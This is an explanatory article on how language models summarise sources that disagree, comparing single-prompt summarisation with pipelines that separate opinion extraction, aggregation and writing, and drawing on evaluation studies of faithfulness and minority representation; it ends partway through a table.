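# Separating aggregation from text generation when language models summarise sources that disagree

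## Summarising sources that disagree: the three stages

Multi-document summarisation produces one short text from several documents on the same subject, such as a week of news reports about an earthquake or clinical studies of one drug. Opinion summarisation is the branch that deals with evaluations. Amplayo and Lapata (2019), in *Informative and Controllable Opinion Summarization*, define it as automatically summarising a set of reviews about a specific target, such as a film or product. The usual tool today is a large language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text, which takes in all the documents at once and returns a fluent paragraph.

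A general summary keeps the most important content, whereas an opinion summary has to cover a range of popular opinions and reflect their diversity, according to *Weakly-Supervised Opinion Summarization by Leveraging External Information* (2019). An opinion summary also centres on aspects, which are features of the thing under discussion that people can take a stance on, such as a film's plot or the size of a hotel's rooms.

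Summarising documents that broadly agree is mainly a matter of shortening them, but documents often disagree. In *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation*, Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify critics' reviews from Rotten Tomatoes. Critics gave openly opposed judgements on at least one aspect of about 40% of the films, and they split especially sharply on 366 films.

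Suppose that ten critics review a film, and that each of them judges the performances, the plot and the pacing as either good or bad:

| Aspect | Critics in favour | Critics against |
|---|---|---|
| Performances | 9 | 1 |
| Plot | 6 | 4 |
| Pacing | 5 | 5 |

The table's ten unfavourable judgements (one, four and five) could come from ten different critics. Each critic would then object to exactly one thing, and none would think that the performances, plot and pacing are all good. So although the table looks like a favourable verdict with a reservation about pacing, the critics may not share that view. A set of sources can have a clear majority on most points and still contain no single position for a summary to report.

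Here are two summaries of the ten reviews. Both read well.

> Superb performances and a satisfying plot carry this drama past its uneven pacing.

> Nine of the ten critics praise the performances. Six find the plot satisfying and four do not, and the critics split evenly over the pacing.

Someone who reads only the first will assume that critics share one view of the film, since it omits the four who disliked the plot. The phrase about pacing is arguably worse because it presents a disagreement among critics as a property of the film. Five critics thought the pacing was good and five thought it was bad, but none called it uneven.

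Aghaebe and colleagues call this problem opinion smoothing. Real disagreement is lost when a summary reduces varied opinions to one sentiment, and minority views are affected most. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) collected 1,000 opinions from people in the United States on each of two questions, one about tariffs and one about how AI changes life. Participants were asked whether they thought their own view was a minority one, and several language models then summarised all 1,000 opinions on each question. Every model represented people who said they held a minority view less well than it represented the other participants. Two questions are limited evidence, though the direction of the result was the same throughout.

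Models also make the opposite mistake and exaggerate minority views. Bhaskar, Fabbri and Durrett (2022), in *Prompted Opinion Summarization with GPT-3.5*, show a hotel summary in which "a few reviewers" find fault with the location. Only one reviewer had complained, about having to drive everywhere, and the model expanded this into a claim that the hotel was not centrally located.

### Faithfulness and diversity

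A summary is faithful when it agrees with its sources, both on individual claims and on how widely each view is held. It can be faithful in one respect and not the other.

The test for a single claim is whether any source supports it. *FactSim* (2026) gives an example that fails, in which GPT-3.5 summarised reviews of a pendant and described it as "recommended". No review recommended it, and the model had inferred the recommendation from the general tone. Bhaskar and colleagues call a claim that passes this test "factual", even if most sources contradict it. If five guests find the rooms small and three find them large, the sentence "The rooms were large" is factual. They use "faithful" to describe the choice of what to include. If eight guests complain of dusty carpets and five of small rooms, and there is space for one complaint, a faithful summary mentions the carpets. Even a faithful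 summary may not tell readers how many guests complained.

Malon (2023), in *Automatically Evaluating Opinion Prevalence in Opinion Summarization*, turns the number of supporters into a score. Earlier evaluations had treated a statement as fully faithful if even one review backed it. Malon argues that a good statement should also be prevalent, in the sense that many reviews imply it. For a summary sentence *y* and reviews *x*₁ to *x*ₘ, the basic measure is

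prevalence(*y*) = (1/*m*) × [*C*(*x*₁, *y*) + … + *C*(*x*ₘ, *y*)],

where *C* equals 1 if the review implies the sentence and 0 if it does not. The full version gives no credit for repetition or for trivial statements such as "It is a shoe". With the ten critics, "The performances are strong" scores 0.9, "The plot works" scores 0.6 and "The plot fails" scores 0.4. All three pass the single-source test, although the last two contradict each other.

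People are poor at this kind of counting. Malon scored human-written summaries of Amazon products, each based on only eight reviews, and they averaged between 0.22 and 0.24. Random sentences from the same reviews scored between 0.18 and 0.19. A simple procedure that kept adding whichever sentence raised the score most reached 0.47. Human reference summaries are therefore a doubtful standard for how widely people hold an opinion.

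However, this measure can also give a low score to an accurate description of disagreement. No single review implies the sentence "The critics split evenly over the pacing", so on a strict reading that sentence scores zero, even when it is the most accurate summary of their views on the pacing. A summary scores well by choosing popular claims, whether or not it tells readers how popular they are.

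Diversity is the degree to which a summary shows the distinct views in its sources, including minority views. It can conflict with faithfulness. "Critics disagree about the performances" is diverse, and it is true because one of the ten critics dissented, but most readers would picture something close to an even split. A summary of sources that disagree therefore needs to include the minority view and give some indication of its size.

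### What passes from stage to stage

A language model that turns ten reviews into a paragraph has to work out what each critic thinks, combine the ten views and put the result into words, all in one step. Letting the model that writes the summary also combine the views is called generation-time aggregation. Nobody can inspect how the model combined them. If four critics disliked the plot and the summary omits their view, a reader who wants to know why has only the reviews to check.

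The alternative is to split the work into three stages with visible output between them. The first stage, extraction, turns each document into opinion records. Each record holds at least an aspect and a stance, and ideally also the source, the reason and the strength of feeling. If the fourth critic writes that the story has run out of road by the second hour, the record might be "critic 4, plot, negative, runs out of ideas, strong". If ten critics each judge three aspects, extraction produces thirty records.

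In the aggregation stage, a stated rule combines the records of all the sources into an aggregate. Counting stances by aspect produces the table above, while keeping the majority stance produces "performances good, plot good, pacing tied". In the final stage, realisation, a language model puts the aggregate into prose without deciding its content. Aghaebe and colleagues built such a pipeline for film reviews. Their aggregation rule comes from belief merging, a family of logical rules that combine inconsistent sets of beliefs into one consistent set.

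Splitting the work does not by itself prevent smoothing. A pipeline with a majority rule could easily produce the first of the two summaries above, because the rule would discard the four objections to the plot before the writing began. But when the stages are separate, anyone can compare the records with the aggregate, see that the rule turned a six-to-four split into "good", and replace the rule.

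The format of the aggregate therefore limits what the summary can report. In *A Training-Free Mixture-of-Agents Framework for Multi-Document Summarization using LLMs and Knowledge Graphs* (2026), the model that writes the final text receives a short summary of each cluster of related content, a score for the cluster's importance, and a yes-or-no flag for conflict within it. The prompt requires the model to acknowledge a conflict wherever the flag is on. This is better than omitting the conflict, but the flag is the same whether sources split nine to one or five to five, so the writing model would have to guess the proportion or leave it out.

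*Attributable by Construction* (2026) describes a richer format. Each claim keeps a pointer to the passages it came from, and explicit links connect contradictory claims so that the disagreement can appear later. Software that groups sentences only by similarity would merge "30 killed" and "47 killed" into one claim with two supporting sources, because the wording is nearly identical. The system therefore checks that two claims imply each other before it merges them. Without this check, the precision of its merging fell from 90 to 71.

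The third stage is unnecessary if a table is enough for the reader. *Beyond Opinion Mining* (2022) counts average ratings and tables of aspects and sentiments, as well as prose, among the recognised types of opinion summary, so the table of the ten critics is already a summary.

### Taste and fact

Whether a summary should preserve a split depends on what the sources disagree about. When they disagree about taste or values, there is no correct answer to find, so the summary should report the split. If five critics liked a film's pacing and five did not, a summary that picks either side is wrong. When sources disagree about a fact, some of them are mistaken. Suppose nine of the ten reviews give the film's length as 118 minutes and one gives it as 181. The summary should not report that critics differ over the length, because somebody has transposed two digits. Here the count is only evidence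 of the correct length, and it is weak evidence if all nine critics copied the figure from the same press release.

In *The Rashomon Wikipedia*, Creanga, Dinu and Dinu (2026) similarly distinguish interpretive disagreements, such as whether a war was justified, from factual contradictions, such as how many people died in it. In their example, one source gives 15,000 casualties and another gives 1,500. Neither source supports the average of 8,250. They recommend reporting the discrepancy because the disagreement is itself a historical fact, but add that this does not make the two numbers equally valid.

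Creanga and colleagues also tested how readily a model invents agreement. They extracted conflicting claims from the Romanian and Turkish Wikipedia articles on Vlad the Impaler's night attack on the Ottoman army in 1462 and asked a model to summarise them. When simply told to summarise, the model scored 0.47 out of 1 for neutrality, often because it had adopted one side's version. When told to attribute each claim and leave the dispute open, it scored 1.00. The test covered a single event, and another language model did the scoring. The perfect score is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers define neutrality as attributing claims without endorsing them, which is what that instruction asked for. The score of 0.97 for a request to write like a peer-reviewed historian is more telling. The model was able to report the conflict, but a plain request for a summary did not lead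 it to do so.

A finer classification comes from Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *DRAGged into CONFLICTS*, who had experts label the search results for 458 queries and matched each label with an appropriate response:

| Relation between the sources | Appropriate response | Queries |
|---|---|---|
| No conflict | Answer directly | 161 |
| Complementary information | Combine the partial answers | 115 |
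| Conflicting opinions or research outcomes | Describe the debate neutrally | 115 |
| Outdated information | Prefer the most recent answer | 62 |
| Misinformation | Disregard the inaccurate source | 5 |

Sources can appear to disagree when their information is actually complementary. For example, sources that differ on whether public transport is faster than driving may be describing different cities, in which case there is no debate to report.

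The third category is more awkward because it mixes questions of taste with questions of fact. Cattan and colleagues put both "Are humans fundamentally good or evil?" and "Is paracetamol more effective than placebo?" in it. The second question has a right answer, even if the studies conflict. A neutral account of the debate is a sensible reply from a search engine that cannot judge the studies. A doctor choosing a treatment needs more than that, and simply counting the studies for and against would give a trial of thirty patients the same weight as one of three thousand.

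Telling these cases apart automatically remains hard. *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?* (Khatri, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports Cattan's team's finding that giving a model the correct label raised the share of appropriate responses by about 24 percentage points. But when Khatri and colleagues asked models to predict the label on 406 of the queries, the most accurate model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, was right 70% of the time. Someone building a summariser for film reviews can choose the label in advance, since nearly everything critics disagree about is taste, but someone building a general search tool can't.

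### Earlier systems

The separation is much older than language models. Text generators of the 1980s typically had a content planner, which selected the information to include, and a linguistic component, which chose the words and arranged them into sentences. Radev and McKeown (1998), in *Generating Natural Language Summaries from Multiple On-Line Sources*, applied that design to conflicting news reports. Their system, SUMMONS, took in templates with 25 fields, such as the victim, the perpetrator and the type of event, which other programs had filled in from articles about terrorism. Explicit operators then compared the templates. The contradiction operator applied when two reports from different sources gave the same location, one was earlier than the other, and at least one further field differed. For the World Trade Center bombing of 1993, SUMMONS produced a text stating that Reuters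 had reported at least six deaths and the Associated Press exactly five. It could attribute these figures only because Radev and McKeown had added fields for the sources by hand, since the extraction programs did not record who had reported what. SUMMONS covered only news about terrorism and produced complete summaries for about half of its 200 test templates. Later researchers kept the design and replaced the handmade parts. Shah, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Nutribullets Hybrid*, credit SUMMONS as the inspiration for their summariser of nutrition studies. *LOOMSUM* (2026), a system for long documents that mix text and tables, still plans the claims in one step and words them in another, but uses language models for both.

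## Deciding whether to separate aggregation from writing

Radev and McKeown had little choice but to separate the stages, because no program of the 1990s could read a set of news reports and write about them in one step. Language models can, so the separation is now optional. Since it takes extra work, the case for it depends partly on how well a model combines sources without it.

### One model doing everything

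*Do Multi-Document Summarization Models Synthesize?* (DeYoung, Martinez and colleagues, 2023) was an early test of whether a summary's overall verdict matched the combined verdict of its sources. It used 9,095 films from Rotten Tomatoes, with about 27 short reviews per film and a brief consensus by the site's staff. It also used roughly 2,600 systematic reviews from Cochrane, a non-profit organisation whose reviewers gather the trials of a medical treatment and pool the results.

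For films, the correct aggregate was the Tomatometer, which is the percentage of a film's reviews that are favourable. DeYoung and colleagues trained a small model to score the sentiment of a text, applied it to each summary, and compared the scores with the Tomatometer. They reported R², the share of the variation in one quantity that the other accounts for, where 1 is a perfect match. They then repeated the comparison after deleting some of the reviews:

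| Source of the film summaries | R², all reviews | R², altered mix of reviews |
|---|---|---|
| AceSum, built for opinion summaries | 0.158 | 0.177 |
| QT, which selects sentences from the reviews | 0.592 | 0.634 |
| PRIMERA, built for multiple documents | 0.608 | 0.572 |
| Flan-T5-XL, a general model | 0.611 | 0.551 |
| GPT-4 | 0.808 | 0.457 |
| Rotten Tomatoes staff | 0.697 | not reported |

These models are now outdated, but even in 2023 GPT-4's summaries matched the critics' overall sentiment more closely than the staff's did. Length may explain part of this lead. GPT-4's summaries averaged 133 tokens (words or pieces of words) and the staff's averaged 31, so the scoring model had more text to judge from GPT-4. Still, the first column gives no evidence that a capable model is bad at averaging.

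A high R² is still compatible with opinion smoothing, because a summary can match the average opinion without reporting any disagreement. If half the critics love a film and half hate it, the Tomatometer stands at 50%, and a lukewarm summary that mentions no dispute matches it perfectly. The prompt also encouraged a single verdict by telling GPT-4 to act as a professional critic and write an "opinionated summary" in its own words. It was worded this way because a plain request had produced a summary of each review in turn.

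The medical results are harder to interpret. DeYoung and colleagues used a program called RobotReviewer to classify whether each summary reported a significant effect of the treatment, then compared its output with the pooled statistics. The two matched for 64.0% of GPT-4's summaries and 68.6% of the human-written ones. But only about a third of the Cochrane reviews had found a significant effect, so a program that always returned "no effect" would have been right about two-thirds of the time. On macro-averaged F1, which gives equal weight to the two possible answers, GPT-4 scored 0.628 and the human summaries 0.577. Neither score is high, and some of the error comes from RobotReviewer.

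DeYoung and colleagues also tested two properties that any reasonable way of combining sources should have. One is that the order of the sources should not matter. They shuffled each set of inputs 100 times (ten times for GPT-4, on a sample, to save money) and summarised every version. The sentiment of the film summaries changed between shuffles, and some models switched between reporting a significant medical effect and none. GPT-4 varied less than most, and QT did not vary at all because its method ignores order.

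The other property is that a summary should change when the balance of opinion changes. If a film has ten favourable and ten unfavourable reviews, deleting five of the favourable ones leaves a third in favour, and the summary should become clearly more negative. DeYoung and colleagues took films with mixed reviews and deleted the favourable reviews in steps of 10%, up to 100%, then did the same with the unfavourable ones. Most models responded too weakly, and their summaries tended to stay positive or negative until the mix had changed a great deal. GPT-4's R² fell to 0.457, below that of much smaller models. On 139 Cochrane reviews with conflicting trials, the researchers removed enough trials to reverse the pooled result, and GPT-4's summaries matched the new result only 53% of the time.

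DeYoung and colleagues could only speculate about the cause. One possibility they suggest is that models had memorised the original summaries in training. This is plausible for GPT-4, because its prompt included the film's title. A model that has learned a film's reputation in training can produce the right verdict without weighing the reviews, but it will go wrong when someone changes them. If GPT-4 did this, the 0.808 also overstates how well it was aggregating.

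### Tests on newer models

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*, the study of public deliberation described earlier, tested 18 models from 2025 and the years just before. The researchers collected 3,000 opinions, 300 on each of ten questions, and had models summarise samples of 10 to 300. Another 4,500 people wrote their own opinions and rated summaries, and the researchers trained a small model, DeliberationJudge, on those ratings. Its scores correlated with human ratings at about 0.48, which makes it a rough judge but a better one than the best general-purpose model, whose scores correlated at about 0.20.

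The 18 models scored between 0.550 and 0.622 out of 1, so the choice of model made little difference. Scores improved as the number of opinions rose from 10 to about 100 and then levelled off. The researchers take the levelling off as a sign that models cannot use very large inputs. It could also mean that the first hundred opinions already covered most of the common views, so further opinions added little that belonged in a short summary.

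The finding on minorities is more informative because the researchers defined a minority in two ways. People who said they held a minority view were underrepresented by up to 0.08 on the tariff question and about 0.02 on the AI question. The researchers also used software to find the opinions with the most unusual wording and reasoning within each group of similar responses, and these were underrepresented by about 0.03 and 0.04. Randomly chosen groups of the same size differed from everyone else by only 0.001 to 0.002, so group size does not explain the result.

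Fewer than 10% of the people were the same in the minority who felt outnumbered and the minority the software identified. One person who felt in the minority had said only that more data was needed on tariffs, which many others also thought. The software picked out someone who shared the common view that tariffs were welcome, but for the rare reason that they restart conversations about race. Counting stances would lose that reason, because it would group this person with everyone else in favour. A separate aggregation stage can protect a minority opinion only if the records include what makes that opinion rare.

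Evidence on the effect of order is mixed. The deliberation study found no meaningful effect, but *Does Every Instance Count Equally?* (2026) found very large ones. It gave models many labelled items in one prompt and placed those with the majority label at the beginning, in the middle or at the end. For every model, accuracy differed by at least 40 percentage points between the best and worst arrangements, and for Gemma 4 26B A4B and Llama 4 Maverick the gap was around 90 points. Models generally did best when the majority came first. Accuracy was often worse than random guessing when the majority came last, and especially when it came in the middle.

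The two results conflict less than they seem to. The deliberation study scored the quality of a summary, which can stay the same even if the model misjudges which side is larger. The 2026 experiment did not involve summaries, and it grouped the items in blocks, which is a harder test than a random shuffle. But blocks are common in practice. Websites that sort reviews by star rating produce them, so anyone who puts all the reviews in one prompt should at least shuffle them.

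### Where aggregation can sit

Between a single prompt and a full pipeline there are several intermediate designs:

| Where the views are combined | What combines them | What a reader can check afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| During writing | The writing model | The sources and the summary |
| In a counting step that the prompt requests | The writing model, guided by its own counts | The counts, if the model wrote them down |
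| In an outline filled by separate readers | The writing model, guided by the outline | Each source's points |
| After writing | A program that chooses among finished drafts | The target and the drafts |
| In a stage of its own | A stated rule | The records, the rule and the aggregate |

The easiest change is to ask the model to count before it writes. *REFER* (Huang, Fayek and Zhang, 2025) bases this on a finding in psychology that people reason better about "30 out of 100" than about "a 30% probability". Its prompt asks the model to count the positive and negative reviews, then write a summary that reflects those numbers. The paper tests five models on sets of eight Amazon reviews and sets of 30 political tweets, some evenly balanced and some split three to one.

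Counting generally made the summaries fairer, meaning that their mix of views was closer to the mix in the sources. It worked best alongside another instruction, such as to think step by step or to be fair. It was least reliable with the smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B. In an example that Huang and colleagues examined, this model described the product without counting first, while the 70B version counted first as instructed.

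In the same study, Huang and colleagues also tested a prompt that stated the true numbers, so that the model only had to write. This produced the fairest summaries. They treat this result as an upper limit, because the true numbers are usually unavailable and a real pipeline would make mistakes extracting them. Even so, it suggests that these models could reflect a distribution reasonably well once they had it, and that much of the unfairness arose in working out the distribution.

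Simply adding more models did not have the same effect. Huang and colleagues had one model write a summary, another count the opinions, a third compare the summary with the counts and a fourth revise the text, with mixed results.

*MODS* (Balepur, Siu and colleagues, 2025) answers debatable questions such as "Is law school worth it?" from about ten documents, processing each document separately. A model first plans a few topics, such as tuition costs and the job market. A second model, the moderator, chooses the relevant documents for each topic and writes a specific question for each document. For each chosen document, a separate model call then takes the most relevant passages and lists the document's points for "yes" and for "no". The system adds these points to an outline under their topic, with the document's number, and a model writes the summary from the outline.

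With three topics, MODS summaries cited 90% of the documents, compared with 52% when GPT-4 received all the documents in one long prompt. Raters gave MODS 4.04 out of 5 for balance and the single prompt 3.54, with almost no difference in readability. When Balepur and colleagues replaced the separate readers with one prompt covering all the documents, the share of documents in the outline fell from 79% to 47%.

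Most of this evidence supports reading documents separately, rather than separating aggregation from writing. A simpler system that summarised each document by itself and then merged the summaries cited 82% of the documents, most of the gain achieved by MODS. MODS has no rule for how much space each view gets, so its outline lists the points but the writing model still determines the proportions. The instructions also favour an even balance between "yes" and "no", which suits a debate between equally reasonable positions but would misrepresent ten critics who split nine to one.

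Aggregation can also come after writing. DeYoung and colleagues had each model write five different summaries of a film. A separate classifier labelled every review as positive or negative, which gave an estimate of the share in favour, and a program kept the summary whose sentiment was closest to that share. For the comedy *You Don't Mess with the Zohan*, the target was 37%, and the five candidates scored 24%, 43%, 29%, 43% and 41%. The program would keep the last, but as printed it is identical to one of the 43% candidates except for the stray words "The script" at the end, so small differences in score can be noise.

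The method helped weaker models considerably. PRIMERA's R² rose from 0.608 to 0.749 and Flan-T5-XL's from 0.611 to 0.769, but GPT-4 gained only 0.006. When DeYoung and colleagues selected GPT-4's summaries using the actual Tomatometer instead of the estimate, R² reached 0.914. Using the same number to select and score summaries favours a high R². Still, GPT-4 had often written a better candidate, and the estimate was not accurate enough to identify it. A separate aggregation stage has the same weakness, because any error in the aggregate carries over into the summary.

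Selection also works only for properties that a program can measure in a finished text. Overall sentiment is a single number, but choosing a draft that is right about the performances, the plot, the pacing and the size of each minority would require many more drafts and a reliable measure for each property. It is simpler to calculate those figures first and give them to the writer.

### Testing the case for a separate stage

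Aghaebe and colleagues argue for separating aggregation from writing in opinion summaries, and Wu (2026), in *Split the Labor*, argues for it in systems that reach a decision from many pieces of evidence. Wu reasons that reading a source well takes context and a feel for nuance, while combining the readings takes fixed arithmetic that treats every case alike. The separation is supposed to bring several benefits, and the evidence for them varies a lot.

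Aghaebe and colleagues' main argument for separating the two steps is that results then depend less on which model is used. In their experiments, small models wrote much better summaries from a ready-made aggregate than from the raw reviews, although strong models such as GPT-5 could combine the reviews unaided. Similarly, Huang and colleagues got better results when they stated the true counts in their prompts.

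But the pipeline still needs a capable model somewhere. Aghaebe and colleagues used a 72-billion-parameter model to extract the opinions, even when a three-billion-parameter model wrote the summary. Balepur and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 and LLaMA-2 had trouble producing structured output at all. Separation therefore moves much of the difficulty from writing to extraction, which can be worthwhile because one good extraction can serve many summaries. Being able to use a weaker model for writing is also the benefit most likely to shrink as models improve.

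Even an excellent summary does not reveal how the model combined the views, so however good models become, a stated rule will still give people a way to inspect and contest the aggregation. For example, a critic whose view is missing could learn that the system drops any view held by fewer than half the reviewers, and could object that the threshold is too high. This matters more in public consultations than in film reviews. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), who favour using AI to support democratic debate, say in *Position* that summaries of thousands of contributions must preserve minority perspectives and match the underlying distribution of preferences. A stated rule at least lets outsiders check whether a system is designed to do that.

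Inspecting the rule helps little if the records are wrong. In MODS, the labels that marked points as "yes" or "no" were about 80% accurate, so a list of thirty points would contain around six mistakes. People also have to be able to follow the rule before they can dispute it. Almost anyone can do that with a count, but few members of the public could with a logical merging operator.

In Balepur and colleagues' tests, citations from a single long prompt were accurate about 96% of the time, against 98% or 99% for MODS. This qualifies Wu's claim that putting everything in one prompt loses track of which source supports which claim, and that recovering this afterwards is an unsolved problem. The long prompt's bigger problem was that it left nearly half the documents uncited. Citations show where a summary's content came from, but they cannot explain what happened to a missing source. A set of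 records can, because every source should have an entry, even if the rule later discards it.

Wu also argues that separate reading confines an error to one source, but it is more accurate to say that separation makes the error easier to find and correct. If a model misreads one review, only that review's record is wrong, but the record still affects the aggregate. If six critics like the plot and four do not, and the extraction model takes one favourable review for an unfavourable one, the aggregate becomes five to five and the summary reports an even split that does not exist. Wu's design also gives each reader a summary of earlier sources, so an early misreading could influence later ones. And a model that regularly mistakes sarcasm for praise will make the same error in many records.

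Separation also doesn't protect against a source that is wrong. *MedMeta* (Ha, Favre and Portet, 2026) tested models on the conclusions of 81 medical meta-analyses, which pool the results of earlier studies. All the models failed to reject factually incorrect evidence and worked it into coherent but false conclusions. Even a perfect extraction stage would copy the false finding into a record. The aggregation rule could discount it only if the record also contained a reason for doubt, such as a small sample or a conflict with better studies.

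The last supposed benefit is the option of reaching no conclusion. A rule's advantage here is that it applies the same adjustable threshold to every case and returns nothing when support falls below it. Wu argues that a model asked for a conclusion will supply one whether or not the evidence supports it. That claim is too strong, because Wu's own readers may answer "insufficient evidence" about a single source, and a prompt could offer the same answer for the whole set.

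There is little evidence so far that abstaining helps. When DeYoung and colleagues let their selection program reject all the candidates for a Cochrane review, it rejected all of GPT-4's candidates for 45% of the reviews. Accuracy on the rest was 64.0%, the same as without abstaining, and macro F1 rose only from 0.628 to 0.653. The program was evidently poor at recognising which reviews were difficult. It took a majority vote of the individual trials, ignoring their size, and relied on RobotReviewer to read them. Wu could not measure the benefit of abstaining, because the test set excluded every case in which "not determinable" was the right answer. Abstaining matters less for questions of taste, where an even split is the conclusion.

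### Costs, and when to use a single prompt

The most obvious drawback of separating aggregation from writing is the extra computation. With ten documents and three topics, MODS may need thirty calls to its readers, in addition to the planning, moderating and writing. Reading each source once, as Wu proposes, takes one call per source. Someone also has to maintain the format of the records, because a change to the extraction prompt can change what the records mean. If the aggregation rule gives more weight to reliable sources, someone has to estimate their reliability, and do so again whenever the model or the material changes.

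A less obvious drawback of separation is the loss of reasoning across sources. Suppose one study reanalyses another's data and reaches the opposite result. A model that reads both can recognise that the reanalysis corrects the original. Reading each study separately would probably produce one record for and one against, which a simple count would report as a tie.

Wu gives four conditions under which splitting pays:

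- The number of sources varies enough between cases that it matters whether the results are comparable.
- Some sources are so much more reliable than others that weighting them changes the decision.
- Someone is obliged to show which sources support the conclusion.
- A wrong answer costs more than no answer.

A hospital that reviews the evidence on a drug probably meets all four. Film reviews meet the first and arguably none of the others, since no critic is more reliable than another about whether they enjoyed a film, and a poor summary harms nobody. This does not rule out a separate stage for opinions, because Wu wrote the conditions for questions with a right answer. For opinions, it matters more whether readers need to know how many people hold each view. A council that has asked residents about a new road needs those numbers, but someone choosing a film may not.

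According to Wu, a single prompt is the better design when sources are few, similar in quality and not in dispute, or when they make sense only in relation to one another, as with a series of letters or a study and its correction. Separating aggregation from writing may not improve overall accuracy. In Wu's comparison on 33 cases, the split system Wu recommends and the single prompt tied on the main accuracy score, though the split system was right more often when it reached a conclusion.

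Some situations need only part of the pipeline. Many review sites already collect star ratings, and a consultation form can ask people whether they support a proposal before inviting comments. A short program can total these responses and place the result in the prompt alongside the comments, much as Huang and colleagues did with the true numbers. This gives the writing model a reliable overall split without extraction. It does not show how opinion divides on each aspect, such as a film's plot or pacing, which still has to be extracted from the text.

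## Turning documents into opinion records

Before extraction starts, someone has to choose what counts as one opinion, which aspects to look for, how finely to grade a stance and what to do when a source doesn't mention an aspect. Each choice affects the counts that reach the summary.

### Designing the record

If a critic complains about the plot in three sentences and each sentence produces a record, that critic counts three times. Aghaebe and colleagues avoid this by treating each review as one reviewer's set of opinions, with at most one score per aspect. A model may handle long documents better in pieces, but the results for each document then have to be combined. *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (2026), a study of UK police logs, started from 3,850 labelled segments and combined their labels so that each of the 2,977 incidents counted once.

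Aghaebe and colleagues use a fixed list of aspects: plot, themes, script, performances, visuals, pacing and overall success. They chose these after running Latent Dirichlet Allocation, a statistical method that groups words that tend to appear in the same documents. A fixed list makes records easy to count because every opinion about pacing carries the same label. But this list has no label for music or humour, even if many critics mention them.

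With an open list, the model names each aspect itself. This can capture aspects a fixed list would miss, such as the music, but it splits the counts for one aspect across several names. In *Adapting LLM-SC to Living Sacred Heritage*, Pant, Newpane and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o to process 2,500 Tripadvisor reviews of Pashupatinath Temple in Kathmandu. The model named rituals, places and other things using the reviews' own words, and the 11,286 resulting records contained 5,906 different names, with separate entries for "cremation" and "cremations". For opinions, they used a fixed list of nine aspects, including ritual experience, crowd management and fairness of access. They read 300 reviews while developing their categories, a sensible precaution before fixing any list.

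The simplest way to record stance is as good or bad. *Large-Scale Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis with Reasoning-Infused LLMs* (2026) uses five levels, which preserve some intensity but create more borderline cases. *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026) treats confusing neighbouring levels as a minor error and misunderstanding the concept itself as a much riskier one. That is reasonable for an average, but labelling a "slightly positive" opinion as "neutral" still removes a supporter from a count.

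On a scale from 0 to 1, a score of 0.5 is ambiguous. A review might get 0.5 for plot because the critic loved half of it and hated the rest, or because the critic described it without judging it. Pant and colleagues told their model to use 0.5 only for equal positive and negative evidence. Aghaebe and colleagues' merging rule accepts any score from 0 to 1, and a 0.5 is equally far from good and bad, so it affects the result no more than a review that never mentions the aspect.

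Most reviews don't mention most aspects. The Rotten Tomatoes reviews in Aghaebe and colleagues' data average 21 words, which is too short to cover seven aspects. Their merging rule ignores the missing values, which is better than guessing, but the records should still show how many are missing. Suppose a film has 94 reviews, the average in this data, and 30 of them mention its pacing, 18 unfavourably. Then 60% of the critics who discussed the pacing disliked it, but they are only 19% of all the critics. "Most critics disliked the pacing" would be unsupported, and nobody could tell that from records that leave out the other 64 reviews.

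A source's silence on a topic is more informative when the same question is asked of every source. Wu's system uses recorded conversations to work out why a business deal succeeded or failed. For each conversation, the model picks one reason from a fixed set or answers "insufficient evidence". Wu argues that picking one reason, such as price, counts as evidence against the others because the model could have picked them instead. The film critics were not asked about pacing, so a critic's failure to mention it tells us little.

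A format for opinions needs separate codes for aspects that the source doesn't mention, aspects it mentions without judging, and aspects it judges both good and bad, because a single "neutral" label wouldn't distinguish between them.

### Three formats and what they lose

Aghaebe and colleagues keep two fields per record, the nutrition summariser of Shah and colleagues kept three, and Wu proposes four. The last example in this table is invented:

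| Format | Example of a record | What has no field |
|---|---|---|
| Aspect and polarity (Aghaebe and colleagues) | Plot; negative | Reason, strength, conditions |
| Food, condition and effect (Shah and colleagues) | Tart cherry juice; melatonin levels; increase | Dose, size and quality of the study |
| Hypothesis, reliability bucket, rationale and provenance (Wu) | Lost on price; high; "the budget was cut"; third call | Strength of the speaker's view |

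Wu's reliability bucket ranks how far to trust the model's reading of a source. It depends on whether the source is long enough to be informative and whether the model gave a reason grounded in it, both of which anyone can observe. Wu rejects using the model's stated confidence because it is poorly calibrated, so a model claiming to be 90% sure may not be right nine times in ten. Researchers can use a labelled sample to measure how often the readings in each bucket are right. Wu's own system does not yet do this and uses weights set by hand.

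The bucket depends partly on the answer. Wu points out that a model is more likely to give a grounded reason when a real one exists, so a high bucket is weak evidence for the hypothesis. A similar field would still be useful for film reviews, because a model can easily misread an ironic six-word review.

A record containing only an aspect and a polarity loses the most information. If a critic calls a film good for children and tedious for their parents, the record becomes either "overall success, positive" or "overall success, negative", and neither is what the critic wrote. The record also omits how strong the opinion is and the reasons for it. Aghaebe and colleagues leave both out of their records, even though they value them enough to ask the model that scores their summaries to extract each opinion's intensity and a short rationale.

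Their results for *The Words*, a drama about plagiarism, illustrate the loss. When GPT-5 summarised the reviews directly, it mentioned praise for Jeremy Irons and for the score, and complaints about heavy-handed narration. None of the ten summaries that models wrote from the merged records mentions any of these. Praise for Irons could be recorded only as a positive opinion of the performances, and no aspect covered the score.

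Later stages cannot recover opinions about an aspect that is missing from the list. If five of 94 critics found the dialogue inaudible and the list has no aspect for sound, their complaint is lost before aggregation begins, and readers cannot tell from the aggregate that anything is missing.

Adding a category helps only if the model can apply it correctly. Pant and colleagues created one for experiences that visitors describe as both positive and negative, such as a cremation that was disturbing but also meaningful. In the 200 reviews they checked by hand, GPT-4o used this category 16 times and the annotators used it three times, but none of their entries matched.

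### How accurately models extract opinions

Valid formatting is now the easy part. Large models returned correctly structured output more than 99.8% of the time in *Large-Scale Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis with Reasoning-Infused LLMs*, even without software to enforce the structure. The content is less reliable. Pant and colleagues had two annotators decide, for each of the 200 reviews and each of the nine aspects, whether the review expressed an opinion and of what kind. The annotators then settled their differences to produce a set of agreed labels:

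| Decision | Agreement between the annotators | Agreement of GPT-4o with the agreed labels |
|---|---|---|
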